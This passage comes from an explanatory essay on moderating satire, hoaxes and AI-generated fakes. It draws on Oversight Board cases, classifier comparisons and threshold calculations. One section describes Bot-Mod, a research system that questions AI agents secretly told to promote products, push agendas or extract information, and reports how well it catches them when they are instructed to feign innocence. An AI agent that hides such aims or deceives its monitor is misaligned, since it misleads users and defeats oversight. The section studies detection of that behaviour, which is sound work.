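Both readings in the first row can be correct. The video mocks the councillor for supposedly excusing rape by refugees, and the mockery depends on the premise that refugees are rapists. A moderator that classifies the video as satire and looks no further will miss this accusation against refugees.

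The ruling also shows why correctly identifying satire doesn't always decide a case. The majority ordered the video removed because of what it alleged about refugees, so the order would stand even if every viewer knew the councillor hadn't spoken the words. Whether the video was presented as fact mattered mainly for the label.

The Board's members had the album, statements from people involved and months to deliberate, and they still disagreed. A model that reached the minority's conclusion wouldn't necessarily have misinterpreted the video. It would be more worrying if the model classified the video as harmless political comedy without detecting the accusation against refugees.

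### A gap in the rules

The Board ruled on a second AI-generated video the same day. A young Muslim woman in Europe had given a news interview as a volunteer for a campaign on women's health education. Someone altered the footage to show her introducing herself as the holder of a new official health role, demonstrating exercises and giving dietary advice while eating junk food. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that AI-altered clips and pictures ridiculing her drew tens of millions of views on Meta's platforms and elsewhere.

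Meta left up an AI-generated video of a female campaigner. Its ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" protects private adults but didn't cover fabrications of what a person said or did, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). The Oversight Board found that the video still broke the bullying and harassment policy and ordered Meta to remove it.

In this case the main obstacle was how Meta had written and interpreted its policy. An AI moderator could have recognised that the video was fake, that its maker wanted to ridicule the woman and that she had never agreed to it. It would still have left the video online if it had applied the policy as Meta did.

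The Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made nine recommendations across the two cases (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

### Posts that nobody reviewed

Some harmful fakes stay up because nobody reviews them. A user in the Philippines who posed as a news source posted an AI-generated video that supposedly showed damaged buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. According to TechSpot, several users reported it, but neither Meta nor outside fact-checkers ever assessed it. The account imitated a news outlet, as in the mayor example, and the case shouldn't have been especially hard to judge.

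Another manipulated video circulated in the Philippines after the former president Rodrigo Duterte's extradition to the International Criminal Court in March 2025, and about 100,000 people saw it. Meta's automated systems flagged it as possible misinformation, made it less visible to users outside the United States and queued it for fact-checkers. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports that the fact-checkers never reached it because of the "high volume of posts".

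The AI had therefore done its part. The Oversight Board agreed that the video could stay up but thought it should have carried a "High-Risk" label. The Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label* notes that the video was nearly identical to others fact-checkers had already examined, so better matching could have helped.

### Satire and art that Meta removed

Meta has also removed posts it should have kept. In 2021 the Board considered a version of the "Two Buttons" meme, in which a sweating cartoon character can't decide which of two buttons to press. Somebody had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag and given the buttons new labels, one denying the Armenian genocide and the other calling its victims terrorists who had earned their fate. The joke is that people who deny the genocide also try to justify it. Two human moderators thought the post broke different rules,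 and Meta removed it.

The Board overruled Meta because the majority thought the meme mocked the Turkish government's position, which would mean human reviewers had misread it. A minority thought the mockery wasn't clear enough, so the Board didn't agree on what the author meant.

The Board also recommended that Meta give moderators proper procedures and incentives to investigate the context of possible satire. By 2024 Meta reported that it had only partly done this, according to the Oversight Board's *Cartoon showing Taliban oppression against women* (2024). That case was about another piece of political satire that Meta had removed by mistake.

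In a second 2021 case, an Indigenous artist in North America posted a picture of a wampum belt about the abuse of children in residential schools. Wampum belts are a traditional form made from woven shells. The work's title, "Kill the Indian / Save the Man", repeats a slogan of the people who ran such schools. An automated system flagged the post as possible hate speech, although no user had reported it. A human reviewer then removed it, and a second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal. Meta admitted the mistake after the Board selected the case.

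The artist quoted the slogan to condemn it, and the post explained this. The automated system probably reacted to the wording, but both people who could have corrected it made the same mistake. Adding a human reviewer helps only if that person has the time and information to reach a different conclusion.

In the Colombian police cartoon case, a human reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images to be removed, and a matching system repeated the mistake by removing other copies. Although 98% of the users' appeals succeeded, Meta didn't take the cartoon out of the bank until the case reached the Board. A better understanding of satire would have helped only when the reviewer added the cartoon, because the matching system didn't interpret it. After that, Meta needed a way to remove an image from the bank when appeals succeeded.

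In a 2024 case, Meta removed a poster edited to show Kamala Harris and Tim Walz grabbing each other's nipples through their clothes, under a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings". It restored the post after the user appealed to the Oversight Board. The Board's *Summary Decision on Satirical Harris-Walz Image* treats the removal as overenforcement against satire, but the known facts don't show whether a person or a machine decided to remove the post.

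Sorting the cases by what went wrong gives a mixed picture.

| Case | Who or what decided | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| "Two Buttons" meme | Human reviewers | Misread satire |
| Wampum belt | A classifier, then two human reviewers | Misread art that quotes a slogan |
| Colombian police cartoon | A human reviewer, then a matching system | One misreading, repeated without review |
| Harris and Walz poster | Unclear | Misread satire |
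| Haifa video | Nobody | No review |
| Duterte video | An automated system, which flagged it | Too little fact-checking capacity |
| Scottish councillor | Nobody at first, then Meta's experts | No review, then a doubtful reading as satire |
| Muslim campaigner | Meta, under its own reading of the rules | A gap in the policy |

None of these cases clearly shows a modern language model mistaking a joke for a factual report. Humans made several of the misreadings, and in others the problem was a missing review or an inadequate rule. But these cases are a poor sample of moderation as a whole, because the Board selects the ones it considers most important. Most of the cases also predate the systems that Meta introduced in 2026.

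### Seven systems, different verdicts

Platforms that use AI also have to choose a model, and their choice can decide whether a post stays up. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* describes how Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania gave the same sentences to seven systems. Two were dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral. The others were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3 and Google's Perspective API, a tool that scores comments for toxicity.

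The researchers generated 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with the name of a group and a hateful phrase, and some sentences also included a weak or strong call to act against the group. The sentences covered every combination of these parts, so the researchers could change one part and keep the rest the same.

The systems often classified the same sentence differently. They were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation than about groups defined by education, class or interests. Their results for statements about Christians also varied widely. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to label a sentence hate speech, while GPT-4o and Perspective were the most measured.

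A small share of the sentences were neutral or positive, including some of the form "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful even in positive sentences, while the other systems seemed to give more weight to the overall sentiment. Focusing on the slur relies on a surface feature, but weighing sentiment isn't reliably better at finding intent, which can depend on who is writing, as with reclaimed slurs.

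Some of the disagreement probably arises because the companies don't all define hate speech the same way, so the study can't separate differences of policy from failures of understanding. The sentences also had no author, audience or surrounding conversation, so there was no real intent to infer. Agreement wouldn't show that the systems were right either, because all seven could have relied on the same misleading word.

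The results show that how a user is treated can depend on which system a platform uses. Fasching thinks it "highly likely" that the major platforms are using or seriously considering these or similar systems, but the platforms don't make clear which ones. The models in the study are now old, so their rankings matter less than the inconsistency between them.

### What appeal figures leave out

Appeals are weak evidence of how often moderators misread satire if few authors appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts that it takes for hoaxes, 100 of the authors appeal and 60 win. If the platform decided every appeal correctly, at least 60 removals were wrong. The other 900 authors may have accepted that they broke the rules or just not bothered to appeal, so the true share of wrongful removals could be anywhere from 6% to 96%.

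The 98% success rate for appeals in the Colombian case is more informative because all the removals involved the same cartoon, so most of the removals that nobody appealed were probably wrong too. The rate can't be used to estimate how often platforms wrongly remove other satire.

To measure how often an AI moderator fails to infer intent, a researcher would also need to know what information the moderator had and why it made its decision. A satirical post might be removed because a model misclassified it as news, because its image matched one in the platform's bank of prohibited images, or because a rule banned it even as satire. If the platform counts all three as misinformation removals, nobody outside the company can tell them apart.

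Hoaxes that a moderator mistakes for jokes are even harder to count, because the people who post them have no reason to appeal. Somebody else has to complain, as the councillor did. Before the Board took up her case, a simple count of reports would have included hers among the complaints that led to no action, along with those from people who had missed a joke.

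## What would make the judgements more reliable?

In several of the cases that Meta got wrong, whoever judged the post knew too little about what it was for. Many research systems also have too little of this information. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, reviewed 42 papers presenting datasets of online abuse and 168 papers on detecting it. They checked how much the datasets and detectors could reveal about intent, because platforms' rules on hate speech and bullying often depend on what the user intended.

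Annotators and detectors usually had very little context. Only 15 of the 42 datasets gave annotators any, such as the surrounding conversation or details about the account. The instructions for 20 of the 42 mentioned intent, counting even passing mentions. Of the 168 detection papers, 16 used information about the account and six used the conversation. One detector, ToxicBERT, flagged "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. The review stops in early 2024, so most of these detectors predate models that can process a whole thread.

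Wang, Koneru and colleagues make four recommendations and name a difficulty with each:

- **Give annotators context and ask them about intent.** They may then agree less often, because people interpret context differently.
- **Build detectors that use context and the platform's policy, and that explain their decisions.** Making a model explainable can make it less efficient.
- **Combine AI with reports and feedback from users.** Groups can organise false reports, and a few very active users can dominate.
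- **Ask users about their intentions when they post.** This slows posting down, which conflicts with how platforms make money.

### Thread, venue and account history

Context can change the correct label for a post. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) describes a study in which the share of posts labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% when people relabelled them after seeing the surrounding conversation. But a classifier did worse when the researchers added the same conversations to its input. Other teams gained between 2 and 6 points of F1 by adding earlier comments, usernames or article titles.

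How a system receives context seems to matter. Brook and Markov asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write background notes on tweets from hate groups' accounts, then gave the notes to a small classifier. The classifier's average F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.75 when they encoded the tweet and the notes separately, but fell to 0.71 when Gemini blended the notes into the tweet.

Context doesn't correct a model's systematic errors either. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Among news comments that human raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. People say "you" more often deep in a thread, so Haiku's labels made conversations look more toxic as they went on. Showing Haiku the comment each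 reply was answering made this false trend stronger. The raters had seen each comment alone, which slightly biases the comparison against Haiku, but the extra context clearly didn't solve the problem.

Telling a model about the site or community where a message appears also has limits. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) reports that language models given a Reddit community's rules were only moderately accurate and did poorly on rules specific to that community. A model would probably learn more about a satire site's jokes from the site's earlier posts than from a written policy.

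Account details can also introduce prejudice. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements, changing only the supposed author. All four agreed less when the statements were attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Rating agreement isn't moderation, but a moderator that reads account profiles could easily have the same bias.

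A platform could give the AI moderator an account's record of satire and corrections while leaving out nationality and other personal details. This would reduce the risk to privacy, which is considerable because years of someone's posts can reveal their religion, health and politics. Software could retrieve only the few earlier posts that are relevant to the case. An account's history would still be no help in judging a new comedian who has none, and it could be misleading if a hoaxer had bought an old account.

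### Asking three questions instead of one

If a platform asks a model "Is this misinformation?", the model has to combine several judgements, and nobody can inspect how it does so. The platform could instead ask separately whether a post is false, whether its author presents it as fact and whether it is likely to mislead people.

| Post | False? | Presented as fact? | Likely to mislead? | Reasonable response |
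|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor picture from the news-style account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Remove it or add a prominent label |
| Recycling headline that many readers believe | Yes, read literally | No | Yes | Show the source more clearly, with no penalty |
| "Civic Portrait No. 4" | Yes, read literally | No | No | Leave it up |
| Sincere claim that the mayor is a lizard | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Leave it up |

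An author who appeals could then dispute a particular answer, and the platform could see which kind of mistake its moderator makes most.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Wu and colleagues tested models on altered news, asking whether each item was misleading and which part of it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 53% of the subtly misleading pictures, but identified the picture as the misleading part in only 36% of cases. The answers to the second question show that some verdicts probably had the wrong basis. The experiment didn't test whether asking the second question improved the verdicts.

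Asking more questions also adds chances for error. If a model answers each of the three correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. The errors may not be independent, because a model that has labelled a post a hoax may give other answers that fit that label. Asking each question in a fresh session should help, though it takes more computing.

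### Declarations and labels

Authors know whether they are joking, so a platform could let them label a post as satire when they upload it. But hoaxers can use the same label, and it becomes weaker evidence of satire as more of them do, like the absurd detail in the Bayesian example.

A hoaxer risks nothing by lying in a declaration that only the moderator sees, whereas one that readers see warns the very people the hoax is meant to fool. But a visible label can also ruin a deadpan joke, which was *The Onion*'s complaint about disclaimers. One compromise would be to keep the declaration private at first and display it if the post spreads well beyond the account's followers. A hoaxer would then risk exposure just as the hoax began to succeed, while the satirist's regular readers would still get the joke unspoiled.

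A label also has to reach the reader, and labels for AI-generated content often don't. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 test in which the publication posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105. In an earlier test, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts. There has been some progress. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* notes that in the newer test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models.

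A satire declaration could get lost too, for instance in a screenshot, and no detector could recover it by examining the pixels.

### Asking the poster

Meta already lets people explain themselves when they appeal. After the "Two Buttons" case, the Oversight Board recommended letting users say that a post was satire, or that they had shared hateful content to condemn it. It also wanted human reviewers to give such appeals priority. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025), users have been able to add context to appeals under any policy since August 2023 on Facebook and November 2023 on Instagram. Users submitted more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024, so having people read every explanation carefully would take a very large staff. The feature also does nothing about hoaxes that Meta leaves up.

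Wang, Koneru and colleagues suggest a prompt that asks people about their purpose when they post or share certain kinds of content. The answers would give the platform evidence of intent, and the pause might make some people reconsider.

A moderator could also question the poster. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bot-Mod, a system the researchers built to question AI agents, which are programs that post by themselves under an owner's instructions. The researchers modelled their test on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. Some agents had instructions to take part honestly, while others had a hidden aim to promote a product, push a political agenda, extract information or spread spam.

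Bot-Mod works as follows:

1. A language model reads the post and assigns a probability to each of the five possible intents.
2. It asks the agent an unexpected question about how it came to write the post.
3. It calculates how likely an agent with each intent would be to give that answer, and updates the probabilities.
4. If it is still unsure, it asks for details that it could check. Finally, it confidently tells the agent that it has an outside goal and invites a correction.
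5. It stops when it is at least 98% sure whether the agent is honest or malicious, or after three questions.

The update resembles Bayes' rule:

P_new(t) ∝ P_old(t) × exp(β × [ℓ(t) − μ(t)])

Here *t* is an intent, and ℓ(t) is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one) of the answer if the agent has that intent. μ(t) is the usual value of ℓ(t) for answers to that kind of question. The constant β, set at 15.4 using training examples, controls how much an answer counts. Suppose ℓ(t) is 0.05 higher than usual for a promoter and the same as usual for an honest agent. The odds that the agent is a promoter rather than honest then rise by a factor of exp(15.4 × 0.05), or about 2.2.

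The table compares Bot-Mod with the same system before it asks any questions. The combined F1 score measures how well each version detects malicious agents and identifies their aim.

| | Familiar communities | New communities |
|---|---|---|
| Combined F1, post only | 0.610 | 0.604 |
| Combined F1, with questions | 0.736 | 0.684 |
| Honest agents wrongly flagged, post only | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| Honest agents wrongly flagged, with questions | 9.1% | 7.0% |

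The other systems that read only the post scored 0.602 or less. Questions helped most with comments, which are shorter than posts and reveal less.

Al-Lawati and colleagues also told the malicious agents to act innocent if questioned. In familiar communities, Bot-Mod caught 71% of them, up from 67% without that instruction, apparently because agents that suddenly claimed innocence didn't sound like ordinary participants. A language model that only read and judged the same answers caught 53%, down from 64%.

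This is good evidence that questions can reveal what an AI agent is hiding, but weak evidence about people. A person can refuse to answer, take a day to think or get a chatbot to write the reply. Bot-Mod's scoring also depends on one language model predicting the wording of another, and people may be harder to predict. None of the agents was a satirist. A real satirist could probably explain the joke, but so could a hoaxer who had prepared an explanation. Each case also took about 18 calls to the moderating model, so a platform could afford this only for a small share of posts.

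### How sure should a moderator be?

Even a fairly capable moderator can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. In an invented example, a million posts include 10,000 pieces of fabricated evidence and 50,000 pieces of satire. If the moderator flags 86% of the fabrications, 30% of the satire and nothing else as fabricated evidence, 15,000 of its 23,600 flags are wrong.

| Type of post | Number of posts | Flagged |
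|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 10,000 | 8,600 |
| Satire | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| Everything else | 940,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 23,600 |

Only 36% of the flagged posts are fabrications. Catching every fabrication would raise that share to 40%, while reducing the share of satire misread as fabrication from 30% to 10% would raise it to 63%. Developers who want fewer wrongful removals should therefore work on recognising satire before trying to catch the remaining fabrications.

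Whether 36% is enough to act on depends on what mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that a post is deceptive, C_wrong the cost of acting against an innocent post and C_miss the cost of missing a deceptive one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when:

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

Suppose a missed fabrication has a harm score of 6 and wrongly removing a post has a score of 4. The moderator should remove a post only if *p*, the probability that it is a fabrication, is above 4 / (4 + 6), or 0.40. If wrongly adding a label has a score of 1, the threshold for a label is 1 / (1 + 6), or about 0.14. The moderator can take a milder action with less certainty because a mistake does less harm.

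If the flag is the only evidence about a post, *p* is 0.36, so the moderator should label the post but not remove it. Removing all 23,600 flagged posts would cost 68,400 (60,000 for the satire removed and 8,400 for the fabrications missed), while leaving everything up would cost 60,000.

This rule assumes that either action prevents all the harm, but some readers will ignore a label. If a label prevents only half the harm, its threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25, and removal has the lower expected cost once *p* passes 0.50. The costs are also value judgements, which a platform should state openly. For false voting instructions, it might set the cost of a miss at 36, which would lower the threshold for choosing removal over doing nothing to 0.10.

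None of this works unless the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the posts given a probability of 0.40 really are deceptive. A moderator that reported 0.99 for all 23,600 flagged posts would remove every one. Language models' raw probabilities can be badly overconfident. Al-Lawati and colleagues corrected theirs by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. The value of T that best fitted their training data was 7.86, which would turn a probability of 99% into 64% if there were only two options. A platform should check calibration separately for satire, because a model can be well calibrated across all posts but far too confident about satirical ones.

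### Sending uncertain posts to people

Calibrated probabilities would also help direct human reviewers to the cases near the thresholds, where they are most useful. In familiar communities, Bot-Mod reached 98% certainty on 21% of cases. It was right on about 93% of those, so it was still somewhat overconfident, and on 77% of the rest. If people reviewed every case in which Bot-Mod stayed unsure, they would review nearly four-fifths of all cases. The share should be much lower on an ordinary feed, where most posts are plainly harmless.

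People would also never see the 7% of confident verdicts that were wrong. A platform could find some of these by having staff check a random sample of confident verdicts.

Human reviewers can also repeat a system's mistake, as they did with the wampum belt. The Oversight Board has urged Meta to let moderators consult local staff about possible satire and escalate doubtful cases. Meta replied that escalating more possible satire might slow its reviews and compete with more severe violations for reviewers' attention. That concern is reasonable, and it is a good reason to escalate only posts where the decision is close and many people are likely to see the result.

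According to the Oversight Board, the language models Meta uses for second opinions concentrate on content already flagged for removal. They could prevent the mistaken removal of a satirist's post, but they would not catch a hoax that no system had flagged.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues against handing even part of this work to language models, because communities settle what their rules mean through deliberation and appeals. Human review of uncertain cases only partly answers this objection, since the model still determines which cases are uncertain. User reports can also help find mistakes, though using them to choose posts for review would be safer than counting them as votes for removal. Human reviewers won't always agree, as Reddit's disputed cases show.

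### A test that shortcuts would fail

To find out whether any of these remedies helps a model infer intent, researchers would need a test that the model can't pass by recognising a source or a phrase. They could ask satirists, artists and reporters to contribute unpublished work and record what each item is meant to do before anyone else sees it. Other writers could produce hoaxes, with a bonus for any that fool both the moderator and ordinary readers. Separate readers would then say how they took each item, which would give the researchers both intended and perceived labels.

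The researchers would next make several versions of each item, changing one thing at a time. Yue and Vance did this when they rewrote "you" in the third person, and two-thirds of the false trend disappeared. Only some of the changes should alter the moderator's verdict.

| Version | What a good moderator would do | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The same picture, with a news caption instead of a joke | Change its verdict | It judges the picture alone |
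| The same false report in a calmer or more dramatic tone | Keep its verdict | It reacts to tone |
| The same post from an account in another country | Keep its verdict | It is biased by the author's identity |
| Satire by a new writer on an unfamiliar site | Recognise it about as often as satire from known sites | It has learned to recognise publishers |
| A hoax with an absurd detail and "satire" in the biography | Still catch it | It trusts cues that anyone can copy |

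The captions need many different wordings, including some that appear only in the final test. The researchers should also keep whole outlets and writers out of any training data.

Scoring complete sets would expose a model that ignores the framing. If it approved all three mayor posts, it would be right about the satirist and the artist but wrong about the news-style account. Its accuracy would be 67%, but it would get no complete set right.

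The results should show how often the moderator misreads satire and how often it misses hoaxes, instead of a single figure for agreement with people. Yue and Vance found that Haiku's ratings of a sample of news comments agreed with human ratings better than Gemma 3 27B's, a Google model (kappa = 0.31 against 0.26). Yet Haiku's ratings made conversations appear to grow more toxic, while Gemma's ratings and the human labels both showed a slight decline in toxicity.

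Researchers would also need a large enough test set. Measuring a 30% error rate on satire to within three percentage points either way would take about 900 independent posts, and different versions of the same joke wouldn't count separately.

People should take the same test as the AI moderators, with the same information. If they can't tell the hoaxes from the satire either, the remedy is probably to give the moderators more context, because a more capable model would still be missing the same evidence.
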